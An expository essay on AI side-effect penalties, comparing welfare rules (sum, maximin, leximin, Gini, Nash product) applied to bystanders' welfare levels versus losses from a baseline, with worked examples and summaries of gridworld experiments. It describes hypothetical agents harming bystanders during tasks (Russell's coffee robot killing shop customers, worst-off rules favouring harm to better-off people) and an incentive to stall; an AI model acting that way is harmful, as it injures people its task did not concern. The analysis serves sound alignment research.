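# Losses from a baseline or absolute welfare levels: what an AI side-effect penalty should aggregate across bystanders

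## How a side-effect penalty counts other people

A side-effect penalty is a term in an AI agent's objective that lowers the agent's reward for effects its task did not call for. AI safety researchers proposed such penalties because designers rarely manage to list everything an agent should leave alone. Many of these effects fall on bystanders, meaning people or other agents who are affected by the agent's actions but did not set its task. With one bystander, the penalty can grow with the harm to that bystander. With several, the designer needs a welfare rule, a formula that combines a number for each bystander into a single number for ranking actions, such as the sum or the number for the worst-off bystander. The designer must also choose whether each number measures how much a bystander lost compared with some reference case or how well off the bystander ends up. The same rule can rank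 the same actions differently depending on that choice.

### Incomplete objectives and the people nearby

Two stock examples, which *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) takes from earlier writers, show how harmful side effects can arise. In one, a robot breaks a vase because the vase stands on the shortest path between two points. In the other, which comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a robot goes out to fetch coffee and kills everyone in the shop who stands between it and the counter. Each robot's objective gives weight only to reaching the destination or getting the coffee, so destroying something else to save a step carries no penalty, even though the objective doesn't reward damage itself.

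*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) points out that an AI scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager makes it harder for the rest of the team to meet. The researchers tested this pattern in gridworlds, small simulated floor plans in which a user and a bystander each walk towards goals while an assistant moves boxes around. The assistant's training rewarded it only for increasing the user's empowerment, a measure of how much a person's own actions affect what happens next. In 27 to 96 percent of the randomly generated layouts, depending on the conditions, the bystander ended up with less empowerment than under a reference assistant. These percentages do not carry over to offices or hospitals, because the layouts were built to bring out the effect. The more useful result is probably that the rate changed a great deal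 with the assistant's objective even when the layouts stayed the same, which makes the objective a reasonable place to intervene.

Not every side effect deserves a penalty. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues informally define a side effect as any change a plan makes to the world that the goal did not explicitly prescribe, including welcome ones. A robot that finishes its work still holding the screwdriver benefits itself but inconveniences anyone else who needs a screwdriver. Alamdari and colleagues quote Amodei and colleagues as saying, "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." They therefore count a side effect as negative when it impedes the future wellbeing or agency of others. Earlier penalties mostly measured how an agent's actions changed its own future abilities, which can misjudge the effect on bystanders who are shorter than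 the agent, have allergies or are locked out of a room.

### The value function as a measure of welfare

To penalize harm to bystanders, the designer needs a number for how each of them is doing. Alamdari's group takes it from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial which actions bring reward. The standard model there has states (ways the world can be), actions that lead from one state to another with certain probabilities, and a reward for each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The value function V of a policy gives, for any state s, the total reward someone can expect from s onwards if they follow that policy:

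V(s) = expected value of (first reward + γ · second reward + γ² · third reward + …)

The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less; with γ = 1 they count in full.

Suppose a student loses one point for each step needed to cook dinner. In a clean kitchen the student needs three steps, so with γ = 1 the value of that state is −3. If a robot has just cooked there and left dirty pans, so that the student needs seven steps, the value is −7. The student has the same actions and goals in both cases. Only the state of the kitchen differs, so the drop in value reflects the robot's effect on the student.

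The running example in this line of work is a shared kitchen. A later restatement, *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024), describes a robot chef in a university dormitory that should clean up, leave some milk for others and avoid contaminating the food of students with allergies. In the formal model, the robot finishes acting before the others begin. They follow fixed policies, and the robot can neither bargain with them nor pay them to behave differently.

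### The augmented reward

The agent usually does not know what the people after it will want. In the 2022 paper, Alamdari and colleagues represent this uncertainty by a finite set of possible value functions and a probability P(V) for each. The set is deliberately flexible: its members can belong to different people, or can be different guesses about one person. The agent then learns from a modified reward. On a step from state s to state s′ by action a, it receives

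α₁ · r₁(s, a, s′), if s′ is not a final state

α₁ · r₁(s, a, s′) + γ · α₂ · F(s′), if s′ is a final state

Here r₁ is the ordinary task reward, and F scores the final state from the others' point of view. Alamdari's group calls the multipliers α₁ and α₂ caring coefficients. With α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0, the agent pursues its original objective and takes no account of anyone else. With α₁ = 0, it ignores its own task reward. A positive α₂ penalizes the agent for a low F. A negative α₂ would reward the agent for making others worse off, a misuse that Alamdari's group warns against.

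The agent receives F only when it finishes, so if F is negative, it may do better by never finishing. This cannot happen if γ = 1, every step gives the agent a negative reward, some policy reaches a final state with certainty, and F is the expected-return version below. A policy with a positive chance of never stopping then has an expected total reward of negative infinity, whereas a policy that stops has a finite one, so every optimal policy stops. Under other conditions, the agent may still have an incentive to stall.

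The paper has three versions of F:

- Expected future return: the sum over all V of P(V) · V(s′).
- Worst-case future return: the smallest V(s′) among the value functions with positive probability.
- Penalty for negative change: the sum over all V of P(V) · min(V(s′), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the state in which the agent started.

Expected return and worst-case return depend only on V(s′), which measures how well off people are at the end. A person who finishes at 15 contributes 15, whether they started at 15 or at 100. Both also reward an agent for helping, since any increase in V(s′) can raise F.

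The change penalty works differently, though its formula looks at first like another sum of levels. For any two numbers,

min(V(s′), V(s₀)) = V(s₀) − max(0, V(s₀) − V(s′))

If a person starts at 20 and ends at 15, both sides equal 15, which is 20 minus a loss of 5. If the same person ends at 30, both sides equal 20, and the gain of 10 is not counted. V(s₀) is fixed before the agent acts, so its probability-weighted sum over all value functions is a constant, and F equals that constant minus the probability-weighted losses. Maximizing F therefore minimizes expected losses relative to the initial state.

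In the preprint of *Be Considerate*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) caution that the best policy under the change penalty might still do harm and then just enough good to make up for it, because the formula compares only the end with the beginning. But it makes this comparison separately for each value function, so a benefit to one person cannot cancel a loss to another unless the designer has merged the two people into a single value function.

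### Two inputs, several rules

A bystander's welfare level, w, is how well off they are after the agent has acted; here it is V(s′). The baseline, b, is the welfare the same bystander would have had in a reference case. Alamdari's group uses the initial state as the reference case, but there are others, such as the agent doing nothing. The loss is b − w, and a negative loss is a gain. The clipped loss, max(0, b − w), keeps losses and sets gains to zero. The student in the dirty kitchen has a baseline of −3, a level of −7 and a loss of 4.

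The welfare rules come from economics. Endriss (2010), in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division*, sets out the main ones as they apply to levels:

- The sum adds up everyone's numbers. It ranks 101 for one person and 0 for another above 50 for each.
- Maximin ranks actions by the level of whoever is worst off under them, and the highest such level wins.
- Leximin is maximin with a tie-break: if the worst-off do equally well, compare the second worst-off, then the third, and so on. Maximin ties the levels (1, 7, 8) with (1, 3, 5), while leximin ranks (1, 7, 8) higher.
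- The Nash product multiplies positive numbers together. The sum ties (4, 4) with (2, 6), but the products are 16 and 12, so the even split ranks higher.

Smaller losses are better, so the counterpart of maximin for losses is minimax loss. Under this rule, the top-ranked action is the one whose largest individual loss is smallest.

Alamdari's group also considers rules that treat people individually, all of which operate on levels. One formula in the 2022 paper gives each person a separate caring coefficient and adds up the weighted expected levels. The group then suggests rewarding the agent according to the worst-off person instead, defined in the preprint as the minimum weighted expected level across people. This rule treats unlikely harms differently from the worst-case version of F. If a student has a one percent chance of a severe allergy, the worst-case version scores the kitchen as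 though the allergy were certain (provided that this gives the lowest value). The worst-off rule first averages over what is known about each student, then compares students. The 2024 restatement adds a generalized Gini rule, which gives larger coefficients to people with lower expected returns.

Klassen's group works in a setting without rewards and uses what is, in the terms above, a weighted sum of clipped losses. Its planner gives a weight to each goal that other agents could reach at the start, then adds up the weights of the goals that the plan puts out of reach. In one example, a robot truck leaves oil in every cell it crosses, and animals cannot enter an oily cell. The direct route to the factory puts a total of three goals out of reach for a beaver and a raccoon, for a score of 3. A route on which the truck cleans up some of the oil scores 1. Goals that were out of reach from the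 start are not counted, so making one reachable earns no credit.

Set out by rule and input, the proposals leave a good deal of the space empty:

| Welfare rule | Fed welfare levels | Fed losses from a baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Expected future return; weighted sum over individuals (Alamdari and colleagues) | Penalty for negative change (Alamdari and colleagues); weighted count of lost goals (Klassen and colleagues) |
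| Worst case | Worst-case future return (Alamdari and colleagues); return of the worst-off person (Alamdari and colleagues) | None: this would be minimax loss |
| Leximin | None | None |
| Nash product | None | None |

The most important gap here is in the second row. The 2022 paper applies a worst-case rule only to levels and penalizes losses only as a sum, so it has no worst-case rule on losses. Replacing the sum in the change penalty with a minimum would not produce one. Suppose one person falls from 100 to 60 and another stays at 20. The smaller of the starting and ending values is 60 for the first person and 20 for the second. The minimum of the two is 20, which is the level of the person who lost nothing. Starting values drop out of the ranking when the formula adds people up but not when it takes a minimum, so a worst-case rule on losses has to subtract the baseline explicitly.

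### Three bystanders

To compare the rules, suppose an agent can complete its task in three ways, A, B and C, which earn the same task reward and differ only in their effect on bystanders. The bystanders, Ana, Ben and Cal, have baseline welfare levels of 100, 50 and 20. Action A takes 40 from Ana, B takes 12 from Ben, and C takes 5 from each of the three.

| | Ana's level | Ben's level | Cal's level | Ana's loss | Ben's loss | Cal's loss |
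|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100 | 50 | 20 | – | – | – |
| Action A | 60 | 50 | 20 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Action B | 100 | 38 | 20 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Action C | 95 | 45 | 15 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Nobody gains from any of the actions, so losses and clipped losses coincide.

The two halves of the table require different knowledge. To say that Cal is worse off than Ana, we must know that a point of welfare means the same for both and that their scales have the same zero. Suppose the zero of Ana's scale is arbitrary, and we subtract 90 from each of her numbers. Her baseline becomes 10, which makes her the worst-off of the three instead of the best-off. Her loss under action A is still 40, because the 90 comes off both the baseline and the level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains the distinction by describing which changes of scale preserve each kind of comparison.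 Comparisons of gains and losses stay the same if everyone's numbers are multiplied by one common factor and each person's are then shifted by a separate amount. Comparisons of both levels and losses stay the same only if the shift is also the same for everyone.

Comparing people's losses requires a common scale, and comparing their welfare levels also requires a common zero. Endriss therefore suggests that where people started at very different levels, it may make more sense to look at what each gained or lost than at where each ended up. The sum of levels is a partial exception to the need for a common zero, because shifting one person's levels by a constant adds the same amount to every action's total and leaves the ranking unchanged. The same shift can change the ranking if the penalty uses the minimum or the product.

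Different people's value functions need not share a scale or a zero. Multiplying all of a student's rewards by ten, or adding a fixed bonus at the end of every dinner the student is going to cook anyway, doesn't change how the student behaves, so watching the student cook will not reveal which numbers are right. Alamdari and colleagues list the problem of scale among the limitations of their method. They suggest that a designer could try to correct for it through the caring coefficients, though the right values may be hard to determine. Applying the rule to losses removes the need for a common zero but not for a common scale.

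The table's numbers for Ana, Ben and Cal are on a common scale with a common zero, so that every rule can be applied to both halves of the table. Even then, each of the three actions ranks first under at least one rule.

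## Summing: when levels and losses agree, and when they do not

If the welfare rule is a sum, levels and losses put the actions in the same order. Write bᵢ for person i's baseline and wᵢ for that person's level after the agent has acted. Then

Σ(bᵢ − wᵢ) = Σbᵢ − Σwᵢ

The agent's action changes the levels but not the baselines, so Σbᵢ is the same number whichever action it takes. An action with a smaller total loss must therefore have a larger total level. The baselines of Ana, Ben and Cal add up to 170, and the three actions compare as follows:

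| | Total level | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Action A | 130 | 40 |
| Action B | 158 | 12 |
| Action C | 155 | 15 |

B ranks first on both measures, C second and A last. The gaps are also the same on both, with B ahead of C by 3 points. The size of the gaps matters when actions differ in task reward. If C earned 5 more points of task reward than B, and the agent weighted task reward and total welfare equally, it would pick C on either measure, because 5 is more than 3.

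The baselines still cancel when the sum is weighted. If a designer counts each of Ana's points double, her weighted baseline is 200 for every action, so the weighted total of the baselines is still constant. Expected levels and expected losses also agree, because probabilities are weights too.

The argument assumes a single baseline for all the actions under comparison. It can fail if the baseline shifts with the agent's own choices, which is a problem with the choice of baseline. Timing also matters, because the agent receives F in the augmented reward only on its last step, so a discount factor below 1 shrinks F more the longer the agent takes. Suppose γ = 0.9, the caring coefficient α₂ is 1, and the agent can carry out B in either one step or two. If F is the total level, 158, it is worth 142.2 after one step and about 128 after two, so the agent has a reason to finish sooner. If F is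 minus the total loss, −12, it is worth −10.8 after one step and about −9.7 after two, so the agent has a reason to delay. The constant 170 no longer cancels because discounting shrinks it by different amounts depending on when the agent finishes. With γ = 1, it cancels between any two policies that are certain to finish.

### Why only the sum has this property

Switching a rule from levels to losses means replacing each person's welfare, w, with w − b, where b is that person's baseline. (This is the loss with its sign reversed, since smaller losses are better.) A rule gives the same ranking for both inputs, whatever the baselines, only if adding a separate constant to each person's welfare never changes its ranking. Economists studied this property in the 1970s to learn which social judgements remain possible when nobody can say whether one person is better off than another.

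d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, imagine a planner who knows how well off each person would be under each of at least three alternatives. A rule must turn any such set of numbers into a complete and consistent ranking of the alternatives. They prove that the utilitarian sum, which ranks alternatives by total welfare, is the only rule that meets four conditions:

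- Independence: the ranking of two alternatives depends only on people's numbers under those two. Their numbers under a third alternative make no difference.
- Strong Pareto: if nobody is worse off under x than under y, x ranks at least as high as y. If somebody is also better off, x ranks strictly higher.
- Anonymity: if people trade their complete sets of numbers with one another, the ranking stays the same.
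- Invariance to individual origins: the ranking stays the same if each person's numbers shift by a separate constant and everyone's numbers are multiples, by one common positive factor, of what they were.

The common factor has nothing to do with the switch from levels to losses, and it is unnecessary. In a later handbook chapter, *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002) show that invariance to the separate constants is enough, provided the ranking depends only on people's welfare numbers. They also need only a weaker Pareto condition, which ranks x higher if everyone is better off under x. This version of the theorem fits side-effect penalties better. Maximin violates strong Pareto because it ignores improvements to anyone but the worst-off, but it satisfies the weaker condition, so the later theorem covers it.

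They adapted the proof from work by John Milnor on decisions under uncertainty, and it is short enough to work through with the three bystanders. B leaves them at levels of 100, 38 and 20, while a new action that takes 4 from each person leaves them at 96, 46 and 16. Both totals are 158.

1. Sort each list from low to high, which gives (20, 38, 100) and (16, 46, 96). Together with the other conditions, anonymity implies that a list ties with any rearrangement of itself, so sorting cannot affect the comparison.
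2. In each position, subtract the smaller of the two numbers from both lists: 16 in the first position, 38 in the second and 96 in the third. The lists become (4, 0, 4) and (0, 8, 0). Each position has lost a separate constant, so by invariance the comparison still comes out the same way.
3. Sort and subtract again. The sorted lists are (0, 4, 4) and (0, 0, 8), and subtraction turns them into (0, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 4).
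4. Sort once more. The lists are now identical, so they tie, and so must the two actions.

Any rule that meets the conditions must therefore treat taking 12 from Ben as just as bad as taking 4 from everyone. Action C takes 5 from everyone, which leaves each person one point lower than the new action does. By the Pareto condition, C therefore ranks below the new action, and so below B. Anyone who wants to rank C first must give up one of the conditions. The same steps work for any two lists with equal totals.

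The consequence for a side-effect penalty is that any other rule covered by the theorem is sensitive to the choice of input: for some baselines and some pair of actions, it ranks the actions one way by levels and differently by losses. The theorem does not say how often this happens, but it doesn't take an exotic case. Consider the generalized Gini rule, which gives the largest weight to whoever is worst off, and let the weights be 3, 2 and 1. Applied to levels, it gives

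- A: 3 · 20 + 2 · 50 + 1 · 60 = 220
- B: 3 · 20 + 2 · 38 + 1 · 100 = 236
- C: 3 · 15 + 2 · 45 + 1 · 95 = 230

so B wins. Applied to losses, with the weight of 3 on the largest loss, it gives 120 for A, 36 for B and 30 for C. The smallest figure is now C's.

Gini weights belong to positions in the ranking, and a shift in someone's numbers can move that person to another position. Weights assigned to specific people avoid this problem. The 2002 chapter drops anonymity, adds a continuity condition (very small changes in welfare cannot overturn a strict ranking), and derives weighted sums with a fixed weight for each person. A designer who gives each bystander a separate caring coefficient can therefore use levels or unclipped losses interchangeably.

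The theorem requires a rule that works on all numbers, so it doesn't cover the Nash product, which works only on positive ones. The 2002 chapter contrasts the Nash product with the sum. On positive numbers, the Nash product replaces the sum if the ranking must stay the same when each person's numbers are multiplied by a separate factor, rather than when a separate constant is added to them. It can be used when people's scales have different units, but its ranking depends on where each scale has its zero.

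The theorem is not an argument for the sum. In their 1977 paper, d'Aspremont and Gevers acknowledge that utilitarianism takes no account of how utility is distributed, and they trace this to the invariance condition. That condition allows a separate constant to be added to each person's utility, which can make Cal's level look higher than Ana's. Someone who thinks Cal's low level gives him a stronger claim than Ana would therefore reject the condition. The same paper derives leximin from a set of conditions that differs in essence only by allowing comparisons of levels across people but not of the sizes of gains and losses.

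Maskin, in *A Theorem on Utilitarianism*, calls the informational basis of their result "somewhat arbitrary", since it permits comparisons of gains and losses while forbidding comparisons of levels. He allows both and still arrives at the sum. His conditions include independence, strong Pareto, anonymity and continuity, and a rule that people who are equally well off under every alternative cannot affect the ranking. This last condition is attractive for a side-effect penalty, because a bystander whom none of the agent's options touches should probably not influence which option it takes. So far, these conditions allow any rule of the form

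Σ g(wᵢ)

where g is an increasing, continuous function, such as a square root, that makes a point matter more to someone who has little. To get from there to the plain sum, Maskin requires that the ranking survive adding the same constant to everyone's welfare and multiplying it by the same factor, which forces g to be a straight line. He notes that this can be too strong. The economist Amartya Sen had suggested that there might be a level of utility "below which misery dominates", and shifting everyone's numbers would move people across it. A function g could bend at such a point. Clipping also bends the scale, but at each person's baseline.

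### What clipping changes

The change penalty of Alamdari and colleagues amounts to a constant minus the expected clipped losses. The idea of comparing the outcome with a reference state came from Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, who applied it to the agent's own ability to complete future tasks. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues show in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others* that the change penalty and Krakovna's formula coincide if the value functions are the agent's own for those tasks, the reference is the initial state, nothing happens by chance and there is no discounting.

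A simple identity shows how far the clipped sum can depart from the plain one. Any loss b − w equals its clipped loss minus the gain, max(0, w − b), and at least one of these two is always zero. Adding up over people and rearranging gives

total clipped loss = total loss + total gain

The plain sum subtracts bystanders' gains from their losses, while the clipped sum counts each gain as zero. The two sums can therefore rank two actions differently only if one action brings a larger total gain than the other. A, B and C bring no gains, so their clipped totals are still 40, 12 and 15.

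To see the difference, suppose a fourth action swaps Ana's and Cal's levels, so that Ana falls from 100 to 20 and Cal rises from 20 to 100, while Ben stays at 50. Sorted by size, the levels are 20, 50 and 100 both before and after.

| | Baseline | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of levels | 170 | 170 |
| Lowest level | 20 | 20 |
| Product of levels | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Sum of losses | 0 | 0 |
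| Sum of clipped losses | 0 | 80 |

A rule that uses only welfare levels, without regard to who has them, cannot distinguish the swap from doing nothing, because the list of levels is the same. The unclipped sum of losses cannot either, because Ana's loss of 80 and Cal's loss of −80 cancel. It ranks the swap equal to doing nothing and above taking 12 from Ben. The clipped sum counts Ana's loss in full and Cal's gain as zero, so it ranks the swap worst of the four actions, with a total twice that of A.

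The clipped sum treats everyone alike. If Ana and Cal had started in each other's positions and then exchanged places, it would still be 80. But calculating it requires matching each person's final level to their baseline, which is impossible from a list of levels without names.

The clipped sum cannot rank actions that make no one worse off. An action that raises all three people by 10 points ties with one that raises them all by 20, because both have a clipped loss of zero. Everyone prefers the second action, so the tie violates even the weaker of the two Pareto conditions. The tie may be acceptable for a penalty meant only to discourage harm, and whether an agent should seek out chances to help is a separate decision.

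The penalty also depends on whether the designer averages before or after clipping. Suppose an agent considers repainting Ben's front door and knows only that he is equally likely to gain 10 points from the new colour or lose 10. His expected level stays at 50, so the expected-return version of F does not change. The change penalty clips each possibility and then averages, which gives ½ · 10 + ½ · 0 = 5. Averaging first and then clipping would give zero. The change penalty therefore discourages actions that could either help or harm someone, even when they affect only one person.

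The penalty is also 5 points if the two value functions belong to different people, each weighted one half, and the agent makes one better off by 10 and the other worse off by 10. Clipping therefore treats a gamble with one person's welfare like a trade-off between two people. A designer may well want to penalize both, but not necessarily to the same degree. Merging people into one value function creates the reverse problem. If Ana's and Cal's values are added together before clipping, the total is 120 both before and after the swap, so the penalty is zero.

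### Kitchens, keys and fences

The 2022 paper by Alamdari and colleagues shows some of these differences in the behaviour of trained agents. The agents learned in gridworlds by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates from experience how much reward each action will eventually bring. In most of the experiments, the agent knew the others' value functions exactly. The researchers built each layout to bring out a particular contrast, so the results are early evidence about how the formulas behave, but they don't show how often the choice of formula would matter in a real kitchen or office.

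Most of these experiments used levels only. In the kitchen experiment, one agent prepares a meal and then another agent uses the same kitchen. Each action carries a penalty of one point. The experiment compared three objectives: the plain task reward, a version modelled on Krakovna's method in which the agent considers future tasks as though it would carry them out itself, and the expected-return version of F with both caring coefficients set to 1. Each cell below gives the extra steps taken by the acting agent, then the extra steps needed by the next agent, both compared with doing the task from the initial state without considering anyone else. The symbol ∞ means the next agent could not do its task.

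| | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0, ∞ | 0, ∞ | 0, ∞ | 0, 0 |
| Future tasks with the agent's own abilities | 1, 0 | 1, ∞ | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
| Expected return of the next agent | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

In the salad case, the agent can spoil the remaining food by leaving the fridge open, and closing it takes one step. In the peanut case, ordinary cleaning takes one step and disinfecting takes two, but the next cook has an allergy and needs the kitchen disinfected. Only the agent that considered the next cook's own value function disinfected it. In the salt case, a tall agent that imagined itself as the next cook could put the salt on the top shelf, where the shorter agent needed an extra step to get it.

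Levels and clipped losses give different results in the cookies case. The next agent wants to bake, and preheating the oven takes two steps. The acting agent has no use for the oven, but it uses one step to turn it on, which saves the next agent two. On levels, this is worthwhile because the 2 points gained exceed the 1 point spent. The paper does not report a run of this case with the change penalty, but under the formula the agent would leave the oven off, because the 2 points are a gain over the baseline and gains are not counted. In the other three cases, the extra steps prevent a loss, so they are worthwhile on both levels and clipped losses.

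The next experiment shows what happens when the agent values such gains too highly. In the craft world, which resembles Minecraft, agents collect materials and take them to a factory to make a box. The factory needs a key, and there is only one. The first agent learned from its own reward plus α₂ times the second agent's expected return, while the second followed a fixed policy that served its own reward. With α₂ = 0, the first agent left with the key, and the second could not make its box. With α₂ slightly above zero, the first agent returned the key on its way out, which reduced its own reward little or not at all and helped the second agent a lot. As α₂ rose further, the first agent also started carrying extra materials to the factory for the second, which was hard work for a small benefit, and the two agents' average reward fell.

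The fall in the average follows from the weights. With α₁ = α₂ = 1 and no discounting, the first agent maximizes the total reward of the two agents, and so their average. With α₂ = 4, it will take 3 extra steps to save the other agent 1, because the saved step counts as 4. Replacing levels with unclipped losses would not help, since levels and unclipped losses give the same ranking at any coefficient. Clipping the losses probably would help, because it ignores gains. Returning the key prevents a loss, so it would still count, but carrying materials for an agent that is already no worse off than at the start produces a gain, which would count as zero however high the coefficient.

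In another experiment, a larger coefficient for one person leads the agent to harm someone else. Three agents walk from the same corner to an exit, and each loses one point per step. One of them has a garden on the shortest path and loses 20 points if anybody walks through it. In their 2024 restatement, Alamdari and colleagues call the gardener Alice and the other walker Bob. The AI agent gives its own reward and Bob's a coefficient of 1. It walks through the garden if Alice's coefficient is 0 and goes around if it is 1. When Alice's coefficient is 10, the agent gives up 50 points to build a fence, which protects the garden but forces Bob to take the longer path too.

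Suppose Bob would otherwise cross the garden once. At a coefficient of 1, preventing the crossing is worth 20 points, less than the 50 points lost by building the fence. At a coefficient of 10, it is worth 200 points, enough to outweigh both the fence and many extra steps for Bob. Unclipped losses would lead to the same fence, because this is a weighted sum with a fixed weight for each person. Clipped losses measured from the initial state would not lead to the fence if Alice's baseline already includes Bob's crossing. Protecting her garden would then be a gain, which clipping ignores, while Bob's detour would still count as a loss. Clipping would therefore spare Bob a detour but leave Alice's garden unprotected.

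The paper also includes a case in which clipping should make no difference. Five other agents each want to fetch a package from a mail room, which requires a key that the acting agent has used. The acting agent can leave the key in a nearby room that two of them can enter, another room that four can enter, or a distant common area open to all five. Here F is the probability that the next agent can start its task, which is 0.4, 0.8 or 1 respectively. The acting agent chose the nearby room with a coefficient of 1, the room open to four agents with a coefficient of 5, and the common area with a coefficient of 25. If all five could have fetched a package at the outset, each one's number is 1 at the baseline and either 1 or 0 afterwards, so nobody can gain. The total loss and the total clipped loss are then equal, and both rank the rooms as the total level does. More generally, the choice of input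 for a sum matters less the closer everyone is to the top of the scale at the baseline.

### The doll

Only one of the experiments compares all three versions of F in the same setting. Six agents enter a gridworld one at a time from different places. Each wants to play with a doll, leave it somewhere for the next agent, and go out the way it came in, at a cost of one point per step. Agent 1 is the one that learns. It gives each agent's value function the same probability and uses a caring coefficient of 10. Its optimal policy depends on F:

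- With expected future return, it puts the doll as close as possible to the majority of the agents.
- With worst-case future return, it puts the doll where the distance to the furthest agent is as small as possible.
- With the penalty for negative change, it leaves the doll where it found it, because moving it would make things worse for agent 6.

Without F, the agent takes the doll away. The version modelled on Krakovna's method leaves it at agent 1's own entrance, where it would be easy for agent 1 to reach if agent 1 came back. In their workshop paper, Alamdari and colleagues report the same behaviour with a coefficient of 5, so the pattern does not depend on the coefficient being exactly 10.

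The published result is a map of where the doll ends up, and it doesn't give a score for each position. A smaller example shows the arithmetic. Suppose five children live along a corridor at positions 1, 2, 3, 4 and 9, and the doll starts at position 7. Each child's welfare level is minus their distance from the doll.

| Where the doll ends up | Total distance | Longest distance | Total clipped loss |
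|---|---|---|---|
| Position 3 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Position 5 | 14 | 4 | 2 |
| Position 7 (start) | 20 | 6 | 0 |

The sum of levels favours position 3, in the middle of the cluster. The worst-case rule favours position 5, halfway between the two children at the ends. The clipped sum favours leaving the doll at position 7. Moving it to position 3 would bring it a total of 14 points closer to the four children on the left and 4 points further from the child at position 9. The unclipped sum counts this as a net gain of 10, but the clipped sum counts only the loss of 4.

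Whatever the layout, no position has a lower total clipped loss than the starting position, though another might tie with it. A clipped loss can never be less than zero, and every child's clipped loss is zero if the doll is back where it started. The change penalty is therefore literally conservative. If the doll had started at position 9, where the total distance is 26, the penalty would have favoured leaving it there.

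The versions of F in the doll experiment differ in more than one way, which affects what each comparison can show. Expected future return and the penalty for negative change both sum over the same value functions with the same probabilities, and differ only in that the first uses levels and the second uses clipped losses. Unclipped losses would have sent the doll to the same place as levels, so the clipping must account for the whole difference. Comparing worst-case return with the change penalty is less informative, because worst-case return takes a minimum over levels while the change penalty sums clipped losses. If the doll lands somewhere else, either change could be responsible. To isolate the effect of a worst-case rule, we have to compare worst-case return with expected return, since both use levels.

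## Worst-off rules on levels: why they can favour harming the better-off

Maximin on levels scores an action only by the level of whoever ends up worst off. With Ana at 100, Ben at 50 and Cal at 20, doing nothing scores 20. Action A takes 40 points from Ana but also scores 20, because she ends at 60, still far above Cal. Action B leaves Ben at 38, so it scores 20 too. Action C takes 5 points from everyone, which lowers Cal to 15, so it scores 15. Maximin therefore ranks C last, even though C takes 15 points in total and A takes 40.

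Maximin does not penalise losses to Ana or Ben until one of them falls below Cal. An agent could take 80 points from Ana and 30 from Ben, leaving all three at 20, and maximin would still rank the result equal to doing nothing. When the agent also has a task to complete, even the smallest advantage for the task decides which of two equally ranked options it chooses. If A were one step shorter than B, the agent would choose A, even though Ana would lose 40 points.

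Leximin breaks the ties, but not in the way one might hope. It compares these sorted lists from left to right:

- Doing nothing: (20, 50, 100)
- A: (20, 50, 60)
- B: (20, 38, 100)
- C: (15, 45, 95)

A and B tie on the first number. On the second, A has 50 and B has 38, so A ranks higher before the comparison reaches the third number, where Ana's loss appears. Leximin therefore selects the option with the largest individual loss and the largest total loss of the three ways to complete the task. Minimax loss would select C. Because Ben has less than Ana, leximin protects him first, however much she loses. Even if B took only 1 point from Ben instead of 12, leximin would still select A, which takes 40 from Ana.

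### From indifference to incentive

So far neither rule gives the agent a reason to hurt anyone. Maximin ranks A and doing nothing equally, and leximin ranks doing nothing higher, so an agent with no task to complete would have no reason to choose A.

That changes if harming Ana helps Cal slightly. Suppose action F (not the scoring function F in the augmented reward) takes 30 points from Ana and gives 2 to Cal, leaving the three at 70, 50 and 22. A robot might do this by moving a shared ramp away from Ana's door to a spot slightly closer to Cal's. The bystanders lose 28 points in total, but the lowest level rises from 20 to 22, so both maximin and leximin rank F above doing nothing. An agent that follows either rule will therefore harm Ana even if it has no task.

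Increasing the agent's concern for others makes this worse. If the agent adds the lowest level to its task reward with a caring coefficient of 1, it will give up as much as 2 points of task reward to carry out F, and with a coefficient of 10, as much as 20.

The number of people harmed makes no difference either. Suppose a thousand people start at Ana's level and each loses 30 points so that Cal can gain 2. They lose 30,000 points in total, but a worst-off rule still favours the change because the lowest level rises to 22. Sakamoto (2025) discusses such cases in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* as a "tyranny" of non-aggregation, and finds it hard to accept that everyone should suffer huge losses for a tiny improvement in the lives of the poor.

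### Gini weights and concave functions

Milder rules also favour people who have less, but they limit how much someone else may lose to help them. The table compares maximin with two generalized Gini rules, whose weights are listed from the worst-off person upwards, and with the sum of the square roots of the levels. Higher scores are better for every rule.

| | Lowest level | Gini, weights 3, 2, 1 | Gini, weights 100, 10, 1 | Sum of square roots |
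|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 20 | 260 | 2,600 | 21.5 |
| Action A | 20 | 220 | 2,560 | 19.3 |
| Action B | 20 | 236 | 2,480 | 20.6 |
| Action C | 15 | 230 | 2,045 | 20.3 |
| Action F | 22 | 236 | 2,770 | 20.1 |

With weights of 3, 2 and 1, the Gini rule ranks A last and doing nothing first. It also rejects F, because Cal's gain of 2 points counts as 6 and Ana's loss of 30 counts as 30. It would accept a smaller loss for Ana, though. Taking 5 points from her to give Cal 2 scores 261, one more than doing nothing, even though total welfare falls by 3 points. Under these weights, a point for Cal is worth up to 3 of Ana's.

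With steeper weights of 100, 10 and 1, the rule ranks F first, then doing nothing, A, B and C, as leximin does. Alamdari and colleagues suggest larger caring coefficients for people with lower expected returns but do not say how much larger. In this example, how much larger they are determines whether the agent protects Ana or harms her.

The number of bystanders matters too. Under a geometric Gini rule, each weight is a fixed fraction of the one before it. If the fraction is one half, the weights are 1, ½, ¼ and so on, and the weights of everyone above the worst-off person add up to less than 1, however many people there are. A gain of 2 points for Cal then outweighs a loss of 2 points for each of a million others, provided they all stay above him. A designer who tests such a penalty with three bystanders would not notice this problem. Sakamoto criticizes the wider family of rules that includes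 this one for protecting minorities too much and neglecting the interests of the whole.

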